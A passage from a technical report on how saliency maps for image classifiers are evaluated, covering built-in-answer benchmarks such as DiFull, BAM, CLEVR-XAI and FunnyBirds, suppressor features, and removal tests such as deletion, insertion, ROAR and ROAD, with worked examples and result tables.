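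A low score also counts against a method when the tester has independent evidence that the model used the object. Suppose edits to the photographs show that the classifier relied on the dog in 95 of 100 cases. The formula at the start of this section then implies that a method scoring 70% must be wrong in at least 25 of the 100, and a method scoring 100% in at least 5. The tester can't calculate either figure without an estimate of $a$. The next section covers benchmarks that solve this problem by controlling what the model uses.

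Comparing two methods on the same network gives a weaker result, but it doesn't require knowing $a$. If one scores 90% and the other 60%, their peaks must fall on different sides of the object's boundary in at least 30% of trials. In each of those trials, at most one of the peaks can show where the model's main evidence was, and we can't tell which from the scores. The method that scores 60% could be the better one if the model often uses the background. The methods may also measure different things, such as sensitivity to small changes and total contribution, in which case each could be right about what it measures.

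If a method has already passed other tests, a low score on one class can reveal something about the model. Testers should therefore report scores by class and look at the misses, starting with the classes that have much lower scores than the others. If the peaks keep landing on the same kind of background, such as corners, water or riding equipment, the next step is to edit some photographs and see whether the model's output changes.

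Looking through maps by hand may miss unexpected patterns. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 VOC classes and missed the aeroplane padding. They found it only after grouping the maps automatically by similarity, a procedure they call Spectral Relevance Analysis. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the procedure produced four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide ones, and hurdles with other surroundings. Because the procedure uses no marked regions, it can also reveal unexpected patterns among the hits.

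## Tests in which the right answer is built in

A tester usually can't tell how often a model relied on the object in a photograph, so a localisation score is weak evidence of faithfulness. Several research groups have therefore built tests in which they control what the model can use. Some plant a clue in the training data and make sure the model has to learn it. Others change the network so that part of the image can't affect the output. The tester then compares the saliency maps with the known answer, and the result is reliable only if that answer is correct.

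### Four photographs in a grid

The grid pointing game puts four photographs of different classes into a 2-by-2 grid and computes a map for each class. If one of the photographs shows a dog, the "dog" map should stay in the dog's cell. The score for cell $i$ is

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive saliency of pixel $p$. A perfect map scores 1 and an even one scores 1/4. Despite the name, this is an energy score with a grid cell as the marked region. It needs no hand-drawn boxes, and pointing at the middle of the picture no longer helps, because the four cells meet there.

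Rao and colleagues used this test to compare layers, with 2,000 maps per method. The test assumes that only the photograph of the dog raises the "dog" score, but nothing in the network enforces this. The convolutional layers run over the whole grid, and the network pools the evidence from every position into one score per class, so the photograph of the cup can also raise the "dog" score.

In one grid used by Rao and colleagues, two opposite corners contain dogs of different breeds. The network classifies each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the features of one dog raise the network's score for the other. Occlusion, which measures changes in that score directly, marks both dogs. The grid score counts the saliency on the second dog as an error, although it correctly shows what the network used. Rao and colleagues suspect that many other low-scoring maps are also correct in this sense.

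### Cutting the connections

To turn the expectation into a guarantee, Rao and colleagues alter the network, in a version of the test they call DiFull:

1. They pass each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately, so that no activation mixes two cells.
2. They give each cell its own copy of the classification head, the last part of the network, which turns feature maps into class scores.
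3. They take the "dog" score from the head that belongs to the dog's cell. All connections from that head to the other cells are zero.
4. They compute a map of the whole grid for that score and apply the formula above.

If $x_1$ is the dog's cell, the score is $f(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=h(g(x_1))$. Changing the other three photographs cannot affect this score, so any saliency on them is an error. Covering those cells with grey would not guarantee this, since a network can respond to the shape and position of a grey patch.

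The disconnected cell in the bottom right corner contains another photograph of the same class as the top left, so a method that highlights that class wherever it appears will wrongly mark both. Rao and colleagues show their scores as plots, so the table gives the results in words. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight each feature map by its effect on the class score.

| Method | Saliency on disconnected cells |
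|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | almost none |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | strong on the second photograph of the same class |
| Layer-CAM | almost none |
| Occlusion | almost none at the input, slightly more at later layers |
| RISE | strong in about half of the grids |

The gradient methods pass because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM fails because it averages the gradients across each feature map and gives every position the same weight, even in the three cells where the gradient is zero. If the second dog activates the same feature maps as strongly as the first, half of the saliency lands on a photograph that can't affect the score. Layer-CAM avoids this because it weights each position separately.

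This failure doesn't occur in every network. At the end of an ordinary ResNet, the gradient is the same at every position, so using a single weight loses no information. The problem can arise in networks that treat positions differently, such as the models Rao and colleagues mention that have learned to use one fixed region of the image.

Rao and colleagues blame RISE's failure on its random masks, because a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever a mask leaves it visible along with pixels that matter. They used 1,000 masks, which leaves a lot of noise. The raised baseline of a raw RISE map may also contribute. If keeping a pixel in the dog's cell visible raised the average score by 50%, the dog's cell would get only 1.5/(1.5 + 3), or 33%, of the saliency even with unlimited masks, unless the tester subtracted the baseline first.

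A third version, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but runs the convolutional layers over the whole grid. Pixels just across a border can then influence the score, so only pixels too far away to reach the head are guaranteed to have no influence. The results are close to those of DiFull, except that the gradient methods put more saliency on neighbouring cells when the map is computed at layers closer to the input. Some of that saliency may be correct.

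### What a pass in the disconnected test is worth

Guided backpropagation gets an almost perfect score on DiFull, although its maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights. It scores well because it can't send a signal through a connection with zero weight. DiFull has no right answer for the inside of the dog's cell, so a good score doesn't show that the pattern drawn there reflects what the network learned. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* therefore describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient.

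The same paper also tests LRP, which localises almost perfectly in DiFull too, but the paper warns that LRP could mark pixels with no influence if a different network computed the same function. For example, suppose the output is $x_1+a-b$, where the hidden units $a$ and $b$ both equal $x_2$. The two copies cancel, so $x_2$ has no effect. But one common LRP rule follows only positive contributions, so when both inputs are 1, it gives half the credit to $x_1$ and half to $x_2$ through $a$. Excitation Backprop also drops negative weights, so it makes the same mistake.

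Passing such a test also doesn't mean that an area with zero saliency in a method's map of an ordinary network had no effect on the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods that are complete, as Integrated Gradients is, and linear, meaning that a feature's attribution in the sum of two models is the sum of its attributions in each. With these methods, a feature with zero attribution may still affect the output, and raising a feature with positive attribution may not raise the output.

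### Objects pasted into scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a benchmark that controls the images and leaves the network intact. Yang and Kim cut ten kinds of object out of COCO photographs and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, producing 1,000 images for each pairing of object and scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained one ResNet50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

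| Accuracy (%) | Full image | Object removed | Scene removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | 91.1 | 9.7 | 93.1 |
| Scene classifier | 94.0 | 95.5 | 9.8 |

With ten classes, guessing gives about 10%, so each classifier depends on its own part of the image. Yang and Kim don't claim to know exactly how important a pasted dog is to either network. They claim only that it matters more to the object classifier, which is enough for three tests:

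- **Between models.** The saliency on the dog should be higher for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the saliency methods. Guided backpropagation changed very little.
- **Between images.** In the scene classifier's map, the dog should get less saliency than the piece of scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often. A region chosen at random meets it about half the time.
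- **Between equivalent images.** Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left all the class scores almost unchanged. The saliency in that region should then change by no more than 10%. Most methods apart from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the dog much more saliency in over 80% of the images.

Failing the third test does not show that a method is wrong, because Yang and Kim kept only positive saliency. A dog whose pixels add 5 to the score and take away 3 would count as more important than scenery that adds 2, even though both raise the score by 2 overall.

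Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was by pasting it into all the images of one scene class, then two, and so on up to ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. The drop stayed between 14 and 21 points for up to six classes, but was 2 points or less from seven classes on. They correlated each method's saliency with this drop. Because the drop changes abruptly rather than gradually, a high correlation mostly means that the method can tell an important dog from an unimportant one.

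The first of these figures also shows that planting a clue doesn't guarantee the network will rely on it alone. Every bamboo forest had a dog and no other scene did, so the network could have identified that class perfectly from the dog. Without the dog, it still recognised 78% of the forests, so it had learned something about bamboo too.

### Making the model use the clue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found the same problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the label. The dataset's creators had assumed that a correct map should highlight only the background. But a model trained on these images was highly accurate whether it was given the animal alone, the background alone, or both.

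They solve this by making everything except the planted clue useless for predicting the label. They take photographs of two similar bird species and give each photograph a new label by coin toss. They then alter the photographs with one label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region, and leave the others unchanged. The bird no longer predicts the label, so a model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%. With 200 test photographs, the probability of reaching 95% by luck is below $10^{-40}$.

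The marked region must also include places where an alteration is missing. If every photograph labelled "dog" has a tag at the top and every one labelled "cup" has a tag at the bottom, a model could predict "cup" from the absence of a tag at the top. A map that highlights the empty top edge would then be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore mark the union of all areas an alteration could occupy, and they criticise earlier benchmarks, including BAM, for omitting places where an alteration is missing.

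They trained 100 ResNet-34 models this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. If these models use only the planted clue, nearly all the saliency should be in the marked region. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best of the five methods. On average it put 69% of its saliency in regions that covered 40% of the image. A map with saliency spread evenly would score 40%, so SHAP's score was about halfway between that and a perfect score. No method was consistently close to 100%.

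The results also depended on the type of alteration. The maps often found a watermark when it was present, but they were worse at showing that its absence had led to the answer. SHAP was better at finding large watermarks than small ones, though users need the most help with clues they can't easily see. As the models became more accurate during training, they had to rely more on the planted clue, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear corresponding rise in saliency.

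High accuracy proves that the model uses the planted clue, but not that it uses nothing else, because a saliency map explains the score, while accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls. Suppose the score is $10t+9b$, where $t$ is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and $b$ is some feature of the bird between −1 and 1. The sign of the score always follows the watermark, so the model is never wrong, yet up to 9/19 (47%) of the credit could correctly go to the bird. Real networks might learn something like this by memorising some of the 2,000 randomly labelled training photographs. Zhou and colleagues argue that any distraction must be small because the models make few mistakes, but this limits only its effect on the answer, not on the score. Some of SHAP's missing 31% may therefore be faithful.

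In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object that a trained model is not guaranteed to use all the designed features and no others. They set the network's weights by hand as well as designing the data, so they know which features the network uses. However, the tested network is then untrained, and saliency methods may behave differently on learned features.

### Rendered shapes and birds

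With computer graphics, testers can control the whole picture. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses images of simple 3D shapes on a grey surface, paired with questions such as what colour the small sphere is. The question determines which object matters, so the right answer for the same image can change with the question. The benchmark has 10,000 images with 3 to 10 objects each, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions that may involve several.

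Arras and colleagues score the maps in two ways. One is the energy score with an exact outline. The other takes the K highest-ranked pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the target objects, and measures the share that lie on those objects. They tested ten saliency methods on a model trained on ordinary CLEVR images, and report that some of the results contradict earlier comparisons. An advantage of this design is that it requires no changes to the model or the images.

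However, the right answer is again an expectation. Arras and colleagues assume that the uniform grey surface contains no information, but an object's shadow falls on it and may help the model recognise the shape. They point out that the objects often stand close together or overlap, which makes it harder for a model to rely on the empty space around them. This reduces the problem but does not remove it.

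*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures what the model uses instead of assuming it. Its birds are assembled from 4 beaks, 3 sets of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. These parts allow 2,592 combinations, of which 50 serve as invented species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

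For each test bird, the tester renders the scene again without one part, such as the beak, and records how much the network's score falls. The tester also adds up the saliency on each part and measures how well these totals correlate with the falls in score. A network trained only on complete birds could give erratic scores when parts are missing, so Hesse and colleagues include birds with missing parts in the training set. If such a bird could belong to several species, all of them count as correct.

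A separate check uses subsets of parts that, by the design of the species, are enough to identify a bird, such as a beak and tail that no other species combines. An accurate model must use at least one of these subsets, but the tester doesn't know which, so the benchmark compares the map with the subset that the map overlaps most. Hesse and colleagues applied these and other checks to 24 combinations of model and explanation method.

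Like occlusion, removing one part at a time can miss redundant parts, and it can give full credit to each of two parts that the model needs together. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats each part as if the model processed it separately. They defend this by pointing out that most saliency maps also give each feature a separate value.

### Features that help without being related to the label

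All these tests need a definition of an irrelevant feature. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues have drawn attention to suppressor features, which are unrelated to the label on their own but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

Suppose a patch of an image gets brighter by 1 when a white dog is present and by another 1 when a lamp is on. A patch of bare wall gets brighter by 1 only when the lamp is on. Call their brightness values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose the four combinations of dog and lamp are equally common. The wall's brightness doesn't depend on the dog, so a model that uses only the wall detects the dog with 50% accuracy. A model that uses only the first patch can reach 75%, because a brightness of 1 could come from either the dog or the lamp. A model that uses both patches can compute $f=x_1-x_2$, which is 1 when the dog is present and 0 otherwise, so it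 is 100% accurate.

The next table gives the credit for the first patch and then for the wall, in two photographs of the dog. A Shapley value is the average change in the output when a feature becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. The last two rows differ in how an unknown feature is filled in. In one, its value comes from a random photograph, and in the other, it comes only from photographs that match the known feature.

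| Credit for first patch, wall | Lamp on (2, 1) | Lamp off (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley, any photograph | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| Shapley, matching photographs | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

All four methods assign the wall some credit in at least one of the photographs, and one assigns it all the credit when the lamp is off. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways of filling in unknown features are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, and here the lamp affects both patches.

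Whether these maps are wrong depends on what the user wants to know. The model does use the wall, so a map that highlights it is faithful in the sense used in this report. But a user who concludes from the map that bright walls are a sign of dogs is mistaken. Haufe and Wilming concentrate on this danger, which is greatest when people use a model to learn about the world. For example, a doctor might mistake a suppressor in a brain scan for a sign of disease.

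Suppressors can also make benchmark scores misleading. In this example, relying on a feature that is independent of the label raises the model's accuracy from 75% to 100%, although Zhou and colleagues argue that relying on such a feature can only lower accuracy. Their own example of an irrelevant feature, a white border on randomly chosen photographs, avoids the problem because the border is also unrelated to everything else in the picture. The grey surface in CLEVR-XAI may not avoid it, because the lighting varies between images and a model could use the surface to correct for this when judging an object's colour. The benchmark would count the resulting saliency as an error. A tester can ensure that a feature is irrelevant by making it independent of the label and all the other features together, or by disconnecting it as in DiFull.

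### From built scenes to real photographs

Yang and Kim concede that a good result on BAM doesn't guarantee correct maps for real photographs, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. This is reasonable if the cause of the failure is also present in real use, as with a method that draws the edges of any object. It is less convincing for Grad-CAM's failure in DiFull, because the cause of that failure can't arise at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet.

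Different methods also fail different tests. Grad-CAM does well on BAM but marks disconnected cells in DiFull. Integrated Gradients passes DiFull but highlights the dog that Yang and Kim had adjusted to leave the output unchanged. A method's result on one of these benchmarks therefore doesn't show how it will do on the others, and the most useful finding is often the specific mistake a test reveals.

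Hesse and colleagues tried to make their scenes more realistic by using photographs as backgrounds and adding textures to the birds' parts. The networks learned to ignore these additions and the results barely changed, so the researchers kept the simpler version. This is some evidence that plain backgrounds aren't the benchmark's main weakness. The experiment didn't test the effect of the many overlapping clues in real photographs, because the five parts still determined the species.

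These tests also cover few newer networks. The preprint *Does Explainability Transfer?* compares itself with six earlier benchmarks, including DiFull, CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds. According to its comparison, FunnyBirds is the only one of these three that covers a vision transformer, and it covers only the original design. None of the three covers the later designs on which Grad-CAM's pointing scores collapsed. The preprint tests those designs, but on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the right answer.

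Zhou and colleagues recommend a check that partly closes both gaps. Before explaining the real model, the user trains models that are certain to use a known feature and checks that the chosen saliency method finds it. Someone worried about the cup in the kitchen photographs could train the same network design on the same photographs, with the labels shuffled and a small object added to one class. If the map misses that object in a model that depends on it, a map of the real model that doesn't highlight the cup is no reason to rule out that the model uses it.

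## Removing pixels to test a map: deletion, insertion and retraining

A removal test works with ordinary photographs and the user's own model, without the specially made images or altered networks that the benchmarks in the previous section need. It doesn't need marked regions either. If a map is right about which pixels mattered most, removing those pixels should lower the "dog" score more than removing others. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two such tests, deletion and insertion, in their paper on RISE.

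### The deletion and insertion curves

To compute the deletion score, the tester replaces pixels, from most to least salient, with a neutral fill such as grey. After each step, the tester runs the model again and records the probability of the class. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early.

The insertion score starts from the other end. The tester begins with an image that is all fill, or a blurred copy of the photograph, and restores the original pixels in the same order. Here a large area is good. If there are $K$ equal steps and $p_k$ is the probability after step $k$, the area is

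$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{K}\Big(\frac{p_0+p_K}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}p_k\Big)$$

Suppose the photograph of the dog and the cup consists of five regions of equal size, and a map ranks them in the order shown below.

| Step | Region | Probability of "dog" after removing it | Probability of "dog" after restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 1 | head | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | body | 0.10 | 0.84 |
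| 3 | cup | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 4 | floor | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 5 | wall | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The deletion score is 0.21 and the insertion score is 0.74. A map with the opposite ranking, from wall to head, would score 0.74 for deletion and 0.21 for insertion. The scores swap because restoring regions in one order produces the same images as removing them in the reverse order.

Both scores depend on how confident the model was to begin with. If every probability in the table were half as large, the deletion score would improve to 0.11 and the insertion score would worsen to 0.37, although the map would be just as good. Dividing each curve by the probability for the intact photograph removes this effect. Li and colleagues instead correct the insertion score by subtracting the model's output for the starting image, so that a map gets no credit for a dog the model can already recognise in the blurred copy.

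### Faithfulness correlation

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. A map that gives the head 100 and the body 1 gets the same scores as one that gives them 51 and 50. Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, also uses the sizes of the numbers. The tester picks a random set $S$ of pixels, adds up their saliency, replaces them with the fill, and records how far the model's score falls. After doing this for many sets of the same size, the tester computes the correlation between the two quantities:

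$$\mathrm{FC}=\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}M_i,\;f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

Here $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ replaced. A value of 1 means that the map's totals have an exact, increasing linear relationship to the drops, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

### When the damage lowers the score

A classifier learns from whole photographs, so a dog with a grey rectangle over its head is unlike anything in its training data. The "dog" score may fall because the evidence has gone or because the model responds unpredictably to such an unfamiliar image, and the curve can't show which. Li and colleagues call this a critical issue, since the output may change enormously even when the tester removes only pixels of low relevance.

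A deletion score depends on how the removed pixels are arranged as well as how many there are. Deleting top-ranked pixels that form one patch leaves a hole, while deleting scattered ones covers the picture in specks, which may confuse the network even if none of those pixels mattered much individually. Gradient methods tend to produce scattered maps, and may get good deletion scores partly for this reason.

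Removing pixels in random order is also a poor baseline, because it too scatters specks over the picture. A faithful map with one compact peak could score worse than random. A fairer control deletes pixels in the order given by another photograph's map, which does damage of a similar shape in places chosen without regard to the photograph being tested.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph and its first steps stay close to it, while insertion starts from a black image, far from anything in the model's training data. This argument is reasonable for the early part of the deletion curve, but the score is the area under the whole curve, and by the end of deletion the images are also almost entirely fill. Stopping after the first 10% or 20% of the pixels would keep more of the advantage.

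The choice of fill can reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose the dog has a black muzzle and a white chest, and the model relies mostly on the muzzle. One map ranks the muzzle first and another ranks the chest first. With black fill, deleting the muzzle leaves the score at about 0.90, while deleting the chest lowers it to 0.60, so the second map looks better. With grey fill, deleting the muzzle lowers the score to 0.35, and the first map looks better. Filling with a blurred copy of the image makes a less abrupt change, but it leaves the dog's rough shape and colours in place, so the model may still recognise what the tester meant to remove.

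Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average value, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image as common references for replacing removed pixels. A stricter choice is to use values that are plausible given the remaining pixels, as in the Shapley values for matching photographs. This keeps the images realistic but requires a good model of what photographs look like. In a removal test, it can also restore the feature that was removed, because the most plausible replacement for a dog's deleted head is another dog's head.

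*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) found little consistency in how papers calculate scores of this kind, and showed that the differences can significantly affect how faithful a method appears.

### Retraining the model: ROAR

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", was published by Hooker and colleagues in 2019 and trains a new network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. The tester computes a map for every training and test photograph, replaces the top-ranked pixels, say 30%, with a fixed colour, and trains the new network on the results. If this network is much less accurate than one trained on photographs with 30% of their pixels removed at random, the pixels ranked highest by the map carry information about the class. The tester repeats this for several percentages and for every saliency method.

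The new network was trained on images with many grey patches, so they should no longer disrupt its predictions. But the map is meant to explain the original network. Suppose either ear is enough to identify a dog, and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map highlights the left ear. After the tester removes it, the new network learns to use the right ear and loses no accuracy, so the faithful map looks no better than a random one. ROAR measures how much information about the label is in the highlighted pixels but not in the rest of the picture, so its results depend on the data as much as on the model.

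The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map follows the outline of a dog, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a network trained on such images can learn to recognise the shape. Its accuracy then stays high, and the map scores poorly even though it traced the dog accurately.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Testing eight methods at five percentages of pixels removed, with three training runs each, means training 120 networks. Computing the maps alone can take impractically long. At the speed Fel and colleagues measured, RISE would need more than six months on one GPU to process ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. According to the comparison in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ROAR covered only gradient methods on convolutional networks.

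### Filling the gaps better: ROAD

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", keeps the original network and improves the fill. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, explain that it grew out of the observation that the shape of the removed area alone can reveal the class. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so ROAD replaces each removed pixel $i$ with a weighted average of its neighbours $N(i)$ and a little noise:

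$$x_i=\sum_{j\in N(i)}w_{ij}\,x_j+\epsilon_i,\qquad \sum_{j\in N(i)} w_{ij}=1$$

Some of the neighbours are often missing too, so the software has to solve the equations for all the removed pixels together. The result blends into its surroundings and has no sharp edge that outlines the dog.

Solving these equations at every step makes ROAD much slower than deletion, though it avoids ROAR's retraining. Averaging neighbours also leaves an unconvincing smooth smear in the middle of a large hole. When the removed pixels are scattered, ROAD can restore each one almost perfectly from its neighbours, so hardly any evidence disappears. A map made of scattered points will therefore get a poor ROAD score even if the points lie on the part of the dog that mattered.

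### Whether the scores agree

Vandersmissen and Oramas compared these scores on ImageNet validation photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG16. They used eight saliency methods, including AdaSISE, a variant of RISE that uses the network's own feature maps as masks, and TAME, which trains an extra component to produce the maps. For deletion and insertion, they filled missing pixels with the dataset's average colour. The table gives the ResNet-50 results, ordered by insertion score.

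| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) | Pointing game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 | 91.9 |
| AdaSISE | 0.635 | 0.129 | 0.166 | 92.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 86.3 |
| TAME | 0.611 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 83.3 |
| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.199 | 80.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 | 83.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 81.7 |
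| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 | 89.5 |

Insertion and deletion rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. RISE is first for insertion but sixth for deletion, while Integrated Gradients is seventh for insertion but first for deletion. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found a similar disagreement on 100 ImageNet photographs. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, but its deletion score of 0.044 was about three times as high as the 0.014 of LRP and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares activations with a baseline.

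Vandersmissen and Oramas attribute much of this to the difference between coarse and scattered maps. They tested the idea by blurring the maps from two gradient methods and rescoring them.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Pointing game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 81.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 0.213 | 82.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 | 89.5 |
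| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 0.185 | 89.0 |

Blurring moves SmoothGrad from last place to third under ROAD, but drops Integrated Gradients from first place for deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* reports the same trade-off within a single method, where a coarser grid improved the insertion score from 0.340 to 0.402 but worsened the deletion score from 0.090 to 0.097. When two methods differ in resolution, their removal scores therefore depend heavily on that difference. Comparing them at matched resolution, as for localisation, would make the result easier to interpret.

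Vandersmissen and Oramas go further and conclude that insertion and deletion define a good explanation in opposite ways. One of their reasons is that, within each method, the two scores correlated negatively across photographs, at between −0.64 and −0.72 after the signs were adjusted so that a positive value meant agreement. The probability that the network gives the class on the unaltered photograph could explain much of this. They computed every map for the labelled class, which ResNet-50 ranked first in only 75.6% of the photographs. When the network gives that class a low probability, both curves stay low, which gives a good deletion score and a bad insertion score whatever the map looks like.

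The same problem affects their comparison of ROAD and deletion. Across photographs, the two tests' scores have a correlation of 0.70 to 0.93, and Vandersmissen and Oramas suggest that a tester might save time by using a simpler test, such as deletion with a blurred fill. But by the averages in the first table, ROAD and deletion rank the eight methods quite differently, with a rank correlation of −0.33, compared with 0.90 between ROAD and insertion. A photograph the network barely recognises will get a low curve with either fill, so a high correlation across photographs doesn't show that two tests would rank the same method highest.

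Vandersmissen and Oramas also compared average colour, random noise and a blurred copy as fills, and compared removing single pixels with removing 9-by-9 blocks. They report correlations between 0.78 and 0.97 and conclude that these choices have only a limited effect on rankings. If they also computed these correlations over photographs, the figures may overstate the agreement. Integrated Gradients falls from first place to seventh under ROAD, which is essentially deletion with a different fill.

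The pointing game barely correlates with any of the three removal scores (between −0.22 and 0.09), and Vandersmissen and Oramas advise against using it to evaluate explanations. The low correlations support the view that localisation and removal tests measure different things, but they don't show that the removal tests measure faithfulness.

A modification of RISE gives a smaller example of the same disagreement. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) replaced the square cells in RISE's masks with irregular polygons, which might fit an object's shape more closely. It also prevented masks that hide all or none of the picture, because they carry no information about location. With a 3-by-3 grid and a 10% chance of showing each cell, for instance, 39% of RISE's masks would hide the whole picture.

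Sakowicz compared the new version, VRISE, with RISE on the ImageNet validation photographs. Insertion and deletion scores improved modestly in every configuration, while the pointing score improved only in those with large occlusions. The gains were greater for photographs with several objects of the same class. The difference between the tests makes sense, because better-shaped masks can reorder thousands of pixels without moving the highest point off the object. With large, heavily blurred cells, the highest point is imprecise and has more room to improve. Whether VRISE looks better than RISE with small cells therefore depends on which test is used. The removal tests also suit both methods, because RISE and VRISE build their maps by hiding parts of the picture.

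### Whether a score ranks methods consistently

A different check is whether one score gives the same ranking from photograph to photograph. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed it from psychology, where researchers ask whether several raters agree. They treat each photograph as a rater that ranks the saliency methods, and measure the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

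$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* mostly tested versions of AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), the average drop in the model's output over the first $L$ removals. The highest agreement it reports is 0.48, for removing the 100 top-ranked pixels and filling with the mean. The methods being ranked included an edge detector, which ignores the model and is easy to rank last, so including it may have raised the agreement.

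An alpha of 0.48 means that the rankings of the methods differ between photographs about half as much as random rankings would. The method with the best average therefore may not give the best map for the next photograph. The average over many photographs can still be stable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average over raters, 100 photographs with an agreement of 0.48 would give a reliability of about 0.99. The formula applies only roughly to Krippendorff's alpha, but it shows that a low alpha isn't a reason to reject every published average. Some of the variation may also be real, since one method may suit photographs of a single large object and another crowded scenes.

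Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the check to scores that don't involve removing pixels. They made grids of four photographs, two of which show the class being explained, and counted positive saliency on those two as correct. For methods with signed maps, they also counted negative saliency on the other two as correct. This gave them seven scores, including precision, the share of positive saliency that falls on the two photographs of the class.

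They tested VGG11 and ResNet50 on three sets of grids. On ResNet50, the alpha for precision was 0.88 with 200 grids of cats and sports cars, which are easy to tell apart, and 0.71 with 10,000 grids from all the ImageNet classes. On VGG11 it stayed below 0.6. Among the methods with signed maps, the alphas for the various scores on ImageNet ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. A score that is reliable for one network may not be for another, so a tester has to check it for each.

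These values are mostly higher than those of Tomsett and colleagues, but alpha depends on the methods and photographs in the comparison, so the difference doesn't prove that grid scores are more reliable than removal scores. A reliable score can also be wrong. For example, a score that always ranked methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with a single salient pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect grid score while giving the user almost no information.

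*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) tries to raise the alpha by changing how the classifier is trained. This could help someone designing a benchmark, but a user who has to explain an existing model can't retrain it without changing the model they need to explain.

### A result that separated nothing

*Does Explainability Transfer?* computed faithfulness correlation for the same methods, networks and photographs as its localisation scores. The averages are all close to zero, ranging from −0.072 to 0.085. To test whether any method was consistently better, the preprint ranked the eleven methods that work on all eight networks and used the Friedman test to check whether the rankings agree more than expected by chance. The $p$-value was 0.57, so there is no evidence that the methods differ on this score. The same test found clear differences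 between them on the pointing game, with a $p$-value below 0.001 even after correction for testing five scores.

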